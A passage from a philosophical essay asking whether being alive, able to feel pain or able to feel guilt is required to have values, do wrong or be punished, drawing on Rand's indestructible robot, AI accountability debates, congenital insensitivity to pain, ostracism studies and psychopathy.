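Nozick seems to have had something like this in mind when he asked why the robot couldn't read *Atlas Shrugged*, find Rand's arguments convincing and act on them. Harry Binswanger, an associate of Rand's, replied in a 1977 letter, since published by Check Your Premises, that the robot would have to be convinced, among other things, that it could not have values. His more serious objection was that it could not even have goals. He imagined the robot gathering stones into piles and leaving footprints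 as it worked. Without some benefit to the robot's life, he argued, nothing would make the piles its goal and the footprints a mere effect. Similarly, we say that the heart beats to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, partly because only the pumping keeps the animal alive.

But we can also tell that the robot is aiming at the piles and not the footprints by getting in its way, without asking whether stones are good for it. A robot built to pile up stones will start again if someone scatters them, and it may go round a wall that blocks it, but it will do nothing if someone rubs out its footprints.

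Binswanger's better reply is that the outcome makes no difference to the robot, even if it keeps trying. A chess program will find a way around almost any obstacle to checkmate, but few people think it minds losing. Minding the outcome does seem to be what is missing, but it is much less obvious that the program would start to mind if it were alive.

### The natural-end reply

Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen answered Nozick in 1978 by reading Rand as a kind of Aristotelian. They argued that life is an ultimate end for any living thing. Anything alive must live as some particular kind of thing, such as a tulip or a human being, so its end is to live as that kind of thing. For a human being, that means living as a rational animal. They meant this to answer another of Nozick's questions, how Rand got from the value of staying alive to the value of living as a person should. *In Defense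 of Natural End Ethics* (Den Uyl and Rasmussen 1983) defended their reading against two further critics, and Rasmussen still described it as a life-based approach to natural purposes in *Neither Stoicist Nor Putnam-Wittgensteinian* (Cato Unbound, 2010).

This theory is more attractive than one on which we value only survival, because it explains why a long life spent unconscious in a hospital bed would not satisfy most people. But "end" can mean either what a living thing's activity tends towards or something worth pursuing. A tapeworm's activity tends towards more tapeworms, and this gives nobody else a reason to help it. Den Uyl and Rasmussen need a further argument to show that what human life tends towards is also what we ought to pursue.

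Their reply also does little to rule out the robot. Its premise is that life is an end for living things, which leaves open whether something that isn't alive could have an end of its own. They could add, as Aristotle would have, that a plant grows from within while a bed is only what the carpenter made it, so a machine's purposes belong to its designer. But a child whose parents wanted a pianist may get her first ambitions from them, and those ambitions become hers if she takes them up. Someone who says that a machine could never take up its purposes in this way needs a reason beyond its having had a designer.

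### Being alive, being breakable and minding

Rand's argument runs together three features that usually come together in animals. They are being alive, being open to damage, and having preferences, in the sense of minding which of two things happens. Other cases separate them:

| | Alive? | Can be damaged? | Can be destroyed? | Has preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
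| A tulip | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A glass vase | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Homeric goddess | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rand's robot | No | No | No | No |

The vase shows that a thing can be breakable without having anything at stake. The tulip is a problem for Rand. If having values requires minding what happens, the tulip has none, so being alive is not enough to have values. If it requires only activity that tends to keep a thing going, the tulip has values, but a machine that recharged and repaired itself would seem to have them too.

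The sea goddess Thetis is the harder case. In the *Iliad*, she cannot die, but she grieves because she knows that her mortal son Achilles soon will. It would be odd to tell her that she has nothing to lose when her son's life is at stake. Similarly, an indestructible robot could still step on a child. Much of morality is like this, since a moral agent has to care what happens to other people, who may be fragile even if the agent is not.

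Rand's robot is as imaginary as Thetis, so anyone who learns from one ought to be willing to learn from the other. Rand's defenders may object that there are no goddesses, and the Atlas Society's *Immortality and Value* makes a similar point about technology that might let people live forever. It argues that an imaginable scenario need not be naturally possible, and that Rand used immortals only to clarify what it is to be alive. That is a reasonable way to use imaginary immortals, including Thetis.

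Some values probably depend on being able to die. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has argued that the Greek gods could not be courageous as humans can, because they never risk everything. If a robot that could not be damaged walked into a fire to save someone, we would be glad, but we wouldn't call the robot brave. It might still be capable of honesty or cruelty.

So the argument depends on preference. Thetis has something at stake, unlike the vase, because she cares what happens to Achilles and the vase cares about nothing. A defender of the living embodiment condition can accept this and reply that perhaps only a being that has to struggle to stay alive could come to care about anything. If so, the story of Thetis gives an immortal a human mother's concern for her child while leaving out the mortality that makes such concern possible.

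### Jonas on metabolism

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the best-known argument for a claim of this kind in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He began with metabolism, the process by which an organism takes in matter, builds itself out of it and expels the waste. Food becomes part of the animal that eats it, whereas fuel leaves a car's engine much as it was. An organism's matter is therefore never quite the same from one week to the next, and the organism remains itself only by continuing to replace that matter.

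Jonas thought that this gave organisms a peculiar mixture of freedom and need, because an organism does not depend on any particular bit of matter but does need a steady supply of it. A machine still exists when it is switched off, whereas an organism ceases to exist if its metabolism stops for long. For Jonas, this is why an organism's own existence is a concern to it. In animals, that concern gives rise to hunger and fear, which connect what the animal sees to what it does.

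Jonas used this account against the founders of cybernetics, who had suggested in the 1940s that a target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully because it corrects its course using the signals it receives. He replied that the torpedo serves the purpose of the sailors, who want to sink the ship, and has none of its own. It has no more interest in sinking the ship than in running out of fuel on the way.

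Jonas improves on Rand by relying on how organisms continue to exist, rather than on the fact that they can cease to exist, which is also true of statues. But his argument has the same gap as hers. Metabolism explains why an organism needs things, but it is much harder to see why an organism that needs something should mind not having it. A tulip metabolises as thoroughly as a tiger does. Jonas was willing to say that even the simplest organisms have some kind of inner life. Readers who find that hard to believe about tulips will think that a nervous system matters more than metabolism, which raises the question of whether the nervous system has to be alive.

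Jonas and Rand also drew opposite moral conclusions. Rand thought that a mortal creature should make its own life its highest value. Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that a newborn baby's vulnerability puts everyone around it under an obligation. His theory is therefore more about who is owed concern than about who can do wrong.

### Robots that have to look after themselves

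The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed making robots more vulnerable, though engineers usually try to make them tougher, in "Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines" (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and so on within the limits it needs to live. Man and Damasio suggested giving robots soft bodies that could tear, with sensors throughout the material, and making each robot responsible for keeping its own internal state within safe limits. Such a robot would have to judge everything it met partly by the effect on itself.

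They were trying to work out whose goals an intelligent machine pursues, a question they thought most work on artificial intelligence had ignored. They argued that animals with minds learn about the state of their bodies through feelings, so thirst, for example, is how a shortage of water feels. A machine with a body to regulate might acquire something equivalent, and might then care about what it did.

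In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested a small part of the idea in software. They trained a neural network to recognise images of handwritten digits and items of clothing, and made what it recognised affect its own ability to learn, so that mistakes could damage or help the network. When they kept changing which labels went with which images, this vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the changes came fastest.

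The experiment suggests that self-regulation can be useful, but it gives no reason to think that the network minded when its learning rate fell. A phone regulates itself in a simple way when it dims its screen to save battery, and nobody thinks it is worried. A soft robot would regulate far more things at once, so the comparison with a phone might be misleading. But Man and Damasio's argument also requires that the right kind of regulation produces feeling, and seeing their robot flinch would not prove that it does.

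### Whether feeling needs a living body

Biological naturalists doubt that copying the regulation would be enough. The American philosopher John Searle used the term "biological naturalism" for the view that brains cause consciousness through their particular biological powers, much as stomachs digest food. A computer simulation of digestion will not digest a pizza, and Searle thought that a simulation of a brain need not be conscious either. But he allowed that an artificial, nonliving device might be conscious if it duplicated the brain's causal powers instead of only simulating them.

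Anil Seth, a British neuroscientist, makes life more central in "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025). The same program can run on many different computers, because what a computer does is separable from what it is made of. Seth doubts that this is true of brains. Brain cells continually produce and repair themselves while they process signals, and one of the brain's most basic jobs is to keep the body alive. If experience grew out of that job, a machine with nothing to keep alive may have no experience, however intelligent it is. Seth presents this as a serious possibility but does not claim to have proved it.

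If we add that only a conscious being can matter for its own sake, the view also has an implication for moral status: a machine that was not alive would have no moral claim on us. Such a machine might still be able to do wrong.

Macnamara's requirement that a responsible agent be capable of guilt would supply the missing step. If guilt is something one feels, and only living things feel, then only living things can be responsible agents. I think most people who are sure that a robot could not really be to blame reason roughly this way. It is a better argument than Rand's because it identifies what life is supposed to contribute, which is the capacity to feel. But it depends on the scientific conjecture that only living things feel, and on the assumption that understanding one's fault without feeling anything would not count as guilt.

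### Penalties that someone can switch off

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, avoids the question of consciousness by asking what makes legal penalties work. Her *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (2018) condenses an article she wrote with two law professors. She sets two conditions for being a legal person: the entity must be able to know the law and carry it out, and the law's penalties must dissuade it. She argues that artificial intelligence does not meet the second.

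On her account, prison and disgrace are punishments for us because humans have a deep aversion to isolation and loss of power. Other social animals share it, and she notes that even a guppy will die of stress if kept from other guppies. The aversion is systemic, affecting the whole animal. A woman awaiting sentence may be unable to sleep, eat or follow a conversation, and she cannot stop this by deciding not to care about prison.

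Bryson contrasts this with a robot that contains a bomb on a timer, set to go off once the robot has been alone for five minutes. Solitude would do the robot far more harm than ten minutes of loneliness does to a person, but it would not necessarily motivate the robot to find company. She asks which other parts of a phone would know or care if someone fitted it with the same device. The address book would work as before. The example is a good reply to the view that being destructible is enough for having something at stake.

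It is less clear that nobody could build the aversion in. In the blog post that became this paper, Bryson wrote that it "cannot be programmed" into a synthetic device. In the longer version, the claim is only that it cannot *easily* be programmed. Her reason is that well-designed systems consist of separate modules, so distress in one part does not spread to the others. Engineers do prefer to work this way, and phones are an example. But a neural network trained as a whole does not divide so neatly, and an aversion it acquired in training might affect much of what it did.

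Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, discuss government offices, where someone has to answer for each decision. They grant that AI systems can easily be made to respond to incentives, but argue that designers can just as easily make the responses stop. A developer, an operator or a capable hacker could remove a system's aversion to a penalty, or delete the memories the aversion depended on. Human aversions to losing status, liberty or bodily integrity are "permanent, intrinsic, and systemic", so a legal system can rely on them. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that only humans should be held accountable as moral agents.

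They also reject a 2004 proposal by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that we could censure a misbehaving program by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this is ordinary computer security. Swatting a fly also gets rid of it, but we don't consider that holding the fly responsible. What happens to one program would not necessarily frighten the others, since they may have nothing that works like fear and no sense of having anything in common with it.

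Human aversions are not quite as permanent as this suggests. Suppose someone slips a burglar a pill that removes all dread of prison until morning but leaves his understanding and self-control as they were. That night he robs a house, knowing that the things in it are not his, because he no longer expects to mind the consequences. The threat of prison could not have stopped him, but the burglary was still wrong. I doubt that many people would excuse him completely, even though he did not choose to take the pill.

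If so, a legal system would be unwise to rely on an aversion that someone can switch off, but the aversion's owner might still be able to do wrong. Lang's unfitness for trial likewise left open whether he had done wrong. This would probably not trouble Schmitz and Bryson, because they define moral agents as those we should hold to account, and they think the purpose of doing so is to maintain or improve society. Someone who thinks wrongdoing comes before the question of what to do about it will find their definition too narrow.

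They would not want a machine in a government office even if its motivation were built in and nobody could remove it. Humans can restrain one another because they have roughly similar powers and motives. Hobbes likewise started from the observation that even the weakest human can kill the strongest. A digital system, however, can be copied or enlarged almost instantly, which is a good reason to be careful about giving machines authority. But a tyrant whom nobody could restrain would still be a wrongdoer, so having equals is not a condition of moral agency.

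### Building vulnerability without life

The obvious reply to Rand is that someone could build a machine with something to lose. Much of a digital system's safety comes from copying. Bryson points out that an artificial intelligence's memories can be backed up, so it is unique only if someone chose to make it so. She recommends against that choice, but a designer could still make it. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described "mortal computation", in which a system learns to use the quirks of its particular hardware, so that what it has learned is useless on any other hardware and is lost when its own fails. Hinton was interested in saving energy. But if such a system were put in a soft body that could tear and had to find its own power, it could lose everything it had, though no part of it would be alive.

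If that machine could have values, Rand was wrong to say that only living things have them. Her defenders might answer that the machine *is* alive, because her definition of life, "a process of self-sustaining and self-generated action", does not mention cells or chemistry. They could then keep her conclusion, but it would exclude only machines that did not have to keep themselves going. The dispute would then be about what counts as a body, which is a pressing question because of language models.

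A biological naturalist would reply that the breakable machine might behave as if it were frightened, but nothing would matter to it, because it would lack whatever in living tissue produces feeling. This position is consistent, but it means giving up the indestructible robot as an argument, because on this view the robot's indestructibility isn't why nothing matters to it.

Anyone who makes a machine fragile in order to give it values has also accepted Rand's claim that a being with nothing of its own to lose could not have any. Thetis is a reason to doubt that claim. If a machine could want a garden to flourish, and mind when frost killed it, the machine would have something at stake even if nothing could damage it. It might be easier to get a machine to mind things by giving it a body to look after, as happened with animals, but that would be a fact about how to build one and would not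 show that having values requires a mortal body.

There is also a moral objection to building such a machine so that we can punish it. Bryson asks what right anyone would have to make something capable of suffering that will be bought and sold. If the machine's aversion were real enough for a penalty to hurt it, switching it off might hurt it too, and its owner would need a better reason than saving electricity.

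## People born unable to feel physical pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, an inherited condition, feel no physical pain from birth. The Scientist's *Life without Pain* describes a boy whose teething sores at four months were severe enough to worry his parents. Two months later his first teeth fell out, and then he bit off part of his tongue with hardly a whimper. Doctors diagnosed the condition after X-rays showed a skull fracture that nobody had noticed.

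*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018) estimates that about one person in a million has the condition. Many of these people have normal intelligence, and they have language and living bodies. But if a moral agent must be capable of being punished, and punishment has to hurt physically, none of them could do wrong. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, so at least one of the two assumptions must be false.

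### What goes wrong in the nerves

Physical pain normally begins in nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to things that could damage the body, such as heat or strong pressure. In congenital insensitivity these cells either fail to develop or fail to pass on their signals. Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification*, name five genes with an established role:

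| Gene | What goes wrong | Other common features |
|---|---|---|
| SCN9A | The nociceptors lack a working sodium channel that amplifies weak signals | No sense of smell, normal intelligence |
| NTRK1 | The nociceptors lack a working receptor for nerve growth factor, so they do not develop or survive | No sweating, dangerous fevers, often intellectual disability |
| NGF | Nerve growth factor itself is faulty | Vary with the mutation |
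| PRDM12 | Cells that should become nociceptors do not | Usually normal intelligence |
| SCN11A | A different sodium channel is overactive, which stops the nociceptors from firing properly | Weak muscles, digestive trouble, itching |

Researchers traced the condition to the gene SCN9A in 2006. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* reports that when researchers put the patients' versions of the gene into cells in a dish, the channel it encodes carried no detectable current. The work began with a boy in northern Pakistan who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died at about 14 after jumping off a roof.

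People with the condition can usually feel a touch on the skin and tell where their limbs are, and some can feel warmth and cold. They seem to cry when they are upset, though not from a scratched eye. But they have no warning of injury, and the harm can be severe. Mckenzie and colleagues cite a hospital where 35 patients with the NTRK1 form had 358 procedures between 1990 and 2013.

The French pain researchers Nicolas Danziger and Jean-Claude Willer described a 32-year-old shop assistant. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Headache* (2005) reprints her story at length. As a child she had broken her nose and forearm, burned her buttocks by sitting on a radiator and burned her scalp in a hot shower, all without pain. Dentists had drilled her teeth without anaesthetic, and she had given birth twice without pain or anaesthetic. She was ticklish, though, and remembered nettles making her itch.

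Suppose a woman like her took money from the till and let a colleague take the blame. It would be very odd to say she had done nothing wrong because she couldn't feel a burn. She would know whose money it was and what would happen to her colleague. The intellectual disability that often comes with the NTRK1 form might be a reason to excuse somebody, but it would be just as good a reason if that person felt pain normally.

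A woman born unable to feel physical pain still has moral status. Someone who held her hand against a hot stove would wrong her even if she had to look down to notice.

### Judging other people's pain

A defender of the pain requirement might say that stealing is too easy a case. Much of morality is about not hurting people, and someone who has never felt physical pain may not understand what is so bad about causing it.

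In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer tested how people with congenital insensitivity to pain judge the pain of others. *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a post on the blog The Neurocritic, describes the design. None of the twelve patients grimaced or pulled away when the researchers pinched them, pricked them or touched them with something at 50°C. The patients and a larger group of people who felt pain normally rated how much various events would hurt on a scale of 1 to 10, from a mosquito bite to having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. The patients rated other people's pain about the same as the larger group did, and were about as likely to see pain in a person's face.

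Patients born unable to feel pain and a comparison group watched video clips of accidents, such as a skateboarder landing on his back or a boxer badly twisting his ankle. The clips did not include the victims' faces or cries. On average, the patients rated the victims' pain lower than the comparison group did, and their ratings varied more. They also found the clips less upsetting. Patients who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire gave higher pain ratings, but this was not true of the comparison group.

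So the patients knew that drilling a tooth hurts, presumably because other people had told them, but were less good at judging how much an unfamiliar accident would hurt when the victim gave no sign of pain. This could matter morally. A boy with the condition might push his sister off a wall without realizing how much the landing would hurt. That would be a fair excuse the first time, but doing it again after she had screamed and his mother had explained would be cruel. We treat ordinary ignorance the same way, as when a man who has never had period pain fails to take it seriously but could listen to people who have had it.

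Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron then scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 healthy people who were watching videos of injuries and of faces in pain, according to *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009). Two regions that researchers associate with pain, the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, responded similarly in both groups. According to a popular theory, we understand another person's pain by running a kind of simulation of it in our own pain system, so people without a working pain system should show little response. "We saw the contrary" of what they expected, Danziger told Science News in *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*.

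The one difference was that, among the patients only, the more empathetic ones showed more activity in regions near the middle of the brain that help people take another person's perspective. Danziger suggested that these patients may have related the injuries to their own emotional pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions another possibility, that a brain that develops without pain organises itself differently.

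People who do feel pain may still rely on it when they sympathise. Ruetgen (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, argues that they do, because a fake painkiller that reduced volunteers' own pain also reduced their empathy for someone else's. This is compatible with Danziger's results if there is more than one way to understand that something hurts. Moral agency requires that understanding, but it should not matter much how a person acquired it.

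### Grief and a missing sense of fear

The French shop assistant had felt physical pain once. Her younger brother died in a car accident, and three weeks later she developed a headache that felt like an enormous weight on top of her head. She couldn't concentrate at work, and neither aspirin nor paracetamol helped. The headache faded after a few days and was gone within two weeks.

Danziger and Willer were cautious about her account because people who have never felt pain sometimes borrow other people's words for it so as not to seem strange, and she might have reinterpreted her grief as a headache afterwards. But her doctor had recorded it at the time, and her description fitted an ordinary tension headache. They concluded that grief can sometimes cause physical pain without any signal from the nerves that normally carry pain.

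Whatever we make of the headache, her brother's death clearly made her suffer. A court could easily punish a woman like her by taking away something she would hate to lose. Even a flogging could punish her. It would not hurt, but it would cut her skin, perhaps cause an infection, and humiliate her in front of anyone watching.

A Scottish woman provides a harder test, because she seems to feel little fear as well as little pain. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) report in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* that she came to a hospital in Inverness at 66 for an operation on her thumb. Patients usually need strong painkillers afterwards, but she took only paracetamol and rated her pain at zero. She had often not noticed burns until she smelled her own burning flesh, and eating Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow".

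Her condition has a different cause from the others'. She inherited two genetic changes that together appear to weaken FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. Anandamide is a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more of it than that of four people tested for comparison. At age 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

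Someone with her temperament might sleep well the night before being sentenced, like the burglar whose pill took away his dread of prison. But people can want to avoid something without dreading it. A relaxed traveller still leaves home in time for her train and is sorry if she misses it. Similarly, a person who never panics could decide not to steal because she would rather spend the next year with her family than in a cell.

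A single patient can support only limited conclusions. Habib and colleagues were looking for new ways to treat pain, so they had no reason to test how she responded to loss or blame. The two questionnaires cover the previous fortnight, and many happy people would score close to zero if it had gone well, yet still be miserable if they lost their home.

### Exclusion and the game of Cyberball

Exclusion is a very old way of punishing people without touching them. An Amish congregation may refuse to eat with a member who has broken his vows and won't repent. He loses company, practical help and his place among people he has known all his life. A hermit would lose much less, as would someone who was about to leave the group anyway.

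Psychologists have studied exclusion mostly with Cyberball, a computer game that Kipling Williams and his colleagues introduced in 2000. A volunteer throws a ball on a screen with two or more other players. She thinks they are real people, but a program controls them. In one version, everybody gets the ball equally often. In the other, she gets a couple of throws at the start, and then the others throw only to each other.

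Being left out of a Cyberball game is a very mild form of exclusion, but people mind it. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies, with 11,869 participants in total. On the first measure taken after the game in each study, such as mood or self-esteem, excluded players scored an average of 1.36 standard deviations worse than included players. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical excluded player was worse off than about 91% of the included ones. By the last measure, taken about five minutes after the game on average, the difference had shrunk to about 0.73 standard deviations.

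Part of the effect probably comes from the questions. A common questionnaire asks players whether they felt rejected or like an outsider, and a player who never got the ball might say yes even if she didn't care. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* reports a finding that is harder to explain away: excluded players still said the experiment had affected them badly several hours later, although the researchers had already told them the truth about it.

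Williams had predicted that exclusion would at first hurt everybody about equally, and that differences between people and situations would matter only later. Hartgerink and colleagues found little support for this. In 52 of the studies, the experimenters also varied something else, such as who did the excluding, and this affected even the first measure. Still, the initial hurt can be hard to avoid. In 2007, Karen Gonsalkorale and Williams told some players that the others belonged to the Ku Klux Klan, and those players also disliked being left out.

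Being excluded in Cyberball is not punishment, because the player has done nothing wrong and nobody accuses her of anything. If being ignored by strangers for no reason can spoil someone's mood, being shunned by her own congregation for something she did is likely to be far worse. But the experiments don't test this, and they can't show whether a person who understands why she was excluded takes it as blame or as bad luck.

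### Whether "social pain" is pain

People in many languages say that rejection hurts, and some psychologists think this is more than a figure of speech. If they are right, the usual non-physical punishments do cause pain, and the shop assistant could feel a kind of pain every time a friend let her down.

The best-known evidence comes from Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams (2003), in *Does Rejection Hurt?*. They scanned people's brains during a game of Cyberball. The participants were 13 college students, according to Scientific American. In the first scan the students only watched, supposedly because of a technical fault. In the second they played normally. In the third they got the ball seven times, then watched the other two players throw it to each other about 45 times.

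The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex was more active when the others left a student out than when they included her. The students who reported the most distress also showed the most activity there. Earlier research had linked this region to how distressing a pain is, rather than where it is or what it feels like. Eisenberger and colleagues suggested that the link evolved because young mammals die if they lose touch with whoever looks after them, so the system that keeps them close may have "piggybacked onto the physical pain system".

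This study was small, and its most striking result was a correlation of 0.88 between brain activity and distress. In 2009 Edward Vul and colleagues used that figure as an example of correlations too high to be believable, given how imprecise brain scans and questionnaires are. The region was also more active than in normal play when the students were only watching and believed that a technical fault was keeping them out. Eisenberger and colleagues inferred that the brain responds even to the appearance of exclusion. It may also be that activity in this region is not a reliable sign of feeling rejected.

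Later research has made the second possibility seem more likely. Ruetgen notes that parts of the cingulate and the insula respond to almost anything that stands out, not only to pain. *Pain Processing after Social Exclusion and Its Relation to Rejection Sensitivity* cites a meta-analysis of rejection studies that confirmed the activity in the insula but not in the dorsal cingulate. In 2016 Tim Salomons and colleagues pressed sharp objects against the skin of two people with congenital insensitivity. The supposed pain regions responded much as they do in other people, but neither person felt pain.

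Choong-Wan Woo and colleagues produced the most direct evidence against a shared system for physical pain and rejection in 2014. They recruited 60 people who had recently been through an unwanted break-up. In the scanner, each person felt painful heat or harmless warmth on the arm, and looked at photographs of their former partner or a friend. The researchers then trained a computer to recognise the fine-grained pattern of brain activity that went with each experience. In new people, it could distinguish pain from warmth 92% of the time, and the former partner from the friend 80% of the time. But neither the pain pattern nor the rejection pattern was any use for detecting the other experience. Pain and rejection therefore seem to involve the same brain regions but unrelated patterns of activity within them.

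This does not prove that rejection isn't painful. Looking at a photograph differs from feeling heat in many ways that have nothing to do with suffering, and a pattern learned from burns might also fail to detect stomach cramps. *Words hurt*, a 2023 paper, still argues that physical and social pain share some brain areas, mainly those concerned with unpleasantness. However, Woo's patterns were unrelated even inside the dorsal cingulate, where the shared unpleasantness was supposed to be. There may not be a single pattern for social pain either. *Neural Patterns of Social Pain in the Brain‐Wide Representations Across Social Contexts* reports that no single network accounted for people's pain ratings for both exclusion and separation.

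People with congenital insensitivity can grieve, but this doesn't settle whether one brain system handles both physical and emotional pain, because they usually lack only a signal from the nerves to the brain. If such a system exists, theirs could still respond to a death in the family. But the shop assistant's experience does suggest that the two kinds of pain are different. She had presumably been grieving for three weeks before her head began to hurt, and when doctors asked her about physical pain, she mentioned the headache.

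Rejection is most plausibly a form of suffering that resembles physical pain in being unpleasant and hard to ignore. "Social pain" is a reasonable name for it, but the name is not evidence that the two are the same. Whether they are makes little difference to punishment, because a man whose family refuses to speak to him suffers just as much whichever part of his brain is involved.

### Shame, prison and fines

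Shame takes away a person's good standing, both in other people's eyes and in his own. In 2004 an American appeal court upheld a sentence that required a mail thief named Shawn Gementera to stand outside a post office for eight hours with a sign saying that he had stolen mail and that this was his punishment. A court can make a man hold a sign, but it can't make him ashamed. Had he been a protester who was proud of breaking the law, he might have been glad of the publicity. Shame also takes little from people who don't care what the onlookers think, or whose friends admire the offence. (Guilt does not need an audience, and offenders who seem to feel none raise a separate problem.)

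The sociologist Gresham Sykes, who studied a maximum-security prison in New Jersey in the 1950s, listed five things that its inmates had lost: liberty, possessions and services, sexual relationships with women, control over their daily lives, and safety from other people. None of these losses depends on being able to feel physical pain. The loss of safety might be especially serious for an inmate with congenital insensitivity to pain, since he could be badly injured in a fight and not find out until the wound became infected.

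How much a person loses by going to prison depends on what they had outside it. In 2011 James Verone, an unemployed man in North Carolina, handed a bank clerk a note demanding one dollar and sat down to wait for the police. He was ill and had no health insurance, and he wanted to see a prison doctor. He was still capable of being punished, because he still valued his health. Prison happened to be better for it than his life outside.

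Fines take money, and with it whatever the offender would have bought. Fifty euros may be a week's food for one driver and too little for another to notice. Finland deals with this by tying many fines to income, and in 2023 a multimillionaire named Anders Wiklöf had to pay €121,000 for driving at 82 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone. Of the four punishments, a fine is also the easiest to pass on to somebody else. A father can pay his son's fine, but he can't serve his son's sentence or be ashamed in his place. If the offender is poor, his children may go without things they need although they have done nothing wrong. (Courts fine companies too, which raises the question of who really pays.)

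A fine is also easy to mistake for a price. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when some day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they kept doing so after the fine ended. Apparently the parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, and stopped feeling bad once they could pay for it. They may well have disliked losing the money, but they did not take it as blame.

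### Pain or an unwelcome loss

These punishments all impose an unwelcome loss. They fit Hart's definition, which does not require pain. Someone might still suspect that pain is the real punishment and that every other penalty is a substitute for it.

A rare condition called pain asymbolia suggests that pain punishes only people who mind it. Doctors have long distinguished insensitivity to pain from indifference to it, although Nagasako (2003) notes that many patients once diagnosed with indifference would now be diagnosed with insensitivity, because examination shows that their nerves are abnormal. People with asymbolia, which usually follows brain damage, do seem to be indifferent. They say that a pinprick hurts, and can describe where and how much, but they may smile and hold out a hand for another. Flogging them would cause pain that they didn't mind. If it punished them at all, it would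 do so through injury or humiliation, as it would for people born unable to feel pain.

Physical pain is neither necessary for punishment nor always sufficient for it. Punishment seems to depend on the offender not wanting the burden. This is why a boxing match, though very painful, is not a penalty for people who chose to box.

The offender probably has to know about the loss, at least if the punishment is supposed to affect her. Suppose a court fines a billionaire €50 for speeding by deducting it from her account, and she never reads her bank statements. This would still be a punishment on Hart's definition, because fines are normally unwelcome. But it won't make her drive more slowly, and she won't know that she has been blamed. It also wouldn't satisfy a retributivist who wants wrongdoers to suffer.

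It is less clear whether she would have to *feel* bad about the loss or only be against it. Aquinas thought that opposition was enough for a demon, which has no feelings in the ordinary sense. People who have never felt physical pain can still be lonely or heartbroken. They have most of the usual human capacity for suffering, so we cannot learn from them whether a being with no such capacity could be punished.

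Even when all offenders can suffer, people disagree about how much their feelings should count. The legal scholar Adam Kolber, one of the subjectivists who want to measure punishment by experience, imagines two offenders who serve equal sentences in identical conditions. One is tormented by prison, while the other finds it unpleasant but bearable. Kolber thinks the first receives a harsher punishment, which is hard to deny if punishment is about suffering. But if courts tried to equalize the suffering, they would have to give a calm, cheerful woman more years in prison than an anxious one for the same crime, and it would be strange to imprison someone longer because she copes well.

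## Offenders diagnosed as psychopaths: punishment without guilt

Psychopaths are reputed to be the opposite of people born unable to feel physical pain, in that they feel pain as much as anyone but feel no guilt about hurting others. Many philosophers have therefore treated them as real examples of people who mind going to prison but cannot understand it as blame. It is much less certain that the offenders clinicians diagnose as psychopaths are really like this.

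### Twenty items and forty points

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley popularised the idea of the psychopath in 1941. The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare turned it into a score with his Psychopathy Checklist, which has twenty items worth up to two points each. Clinicians study a person's records, interview him, and rate traits such as glibness and behaviours such as juvenile delinquency, according to The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?* (2025). In the United States, scores have influenced decisions about parole and the death penalty.

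An average person would score 5 or 6, according to the University of Toronto's *Outdated understanding of psychopathy impairs treatment, contributes to stigma*. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30 in North America and 25 in Europe, so a man who scores 27 could be diagnosed as a psychopath in London but not in Chicago. The standard American manual of mental disorders doesn't include psychopathy, as the forensic psychologist Ava Green points out in *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*. Its nearest diagnosis is antisocial personality disorder, which is mostly about behaviour.

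The checklist's items fall into two main groups. One covers personality and emotion, including superficial charm, shallow feelings and lack of remorse or guilt. The other covers an impulsive and antisocial way of life. Lack of remorse is only one of the twenty items, so a man could in principle feel a great deal of remorse and still pass the threshold through his scores on the other nineteen.

### Minding prison without feeling guilty

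Suppose a man called Carl cheats a pensioner out of her savings. He hates prison, and he would have left her alone if he had expected to get caught. He can say that fraud is wrong and explain why people think so. But he is bored when she tells the court how she lives now, and he regards his sentence as the result of a bad gamble. Carl minds being punished and can change his conduct because of it, but he does not see the punishment as blame he has any reason to accept.

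He also escapes the guilt that other wrongdoers suffer even when no court punishes them. The Roman poet Juvenal wrote that the first punishment of the guilty is that they can never acquit themselves. Some people even seem to welcome pain when they feel guilty. In 2011 Brock Bastian and colleagues reported that volunteers who had just written about rejecting somebody held a hand in icy water for longer than those who had written about an everyday encounter. The cold water also reduced their guilt.

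Guilt may be what wrongdoers deserve, as the philosopher Randolph Clarke has argued, even though it is not punishment in the strict sense, because nobody with authority imposes it. If so, a judge can send Carl to prison but cannot give him what he deserves. That doesn't show he deserves nothing, since a murderer who dies before the police find him also escapes what he deserved.

### Duff on repentance

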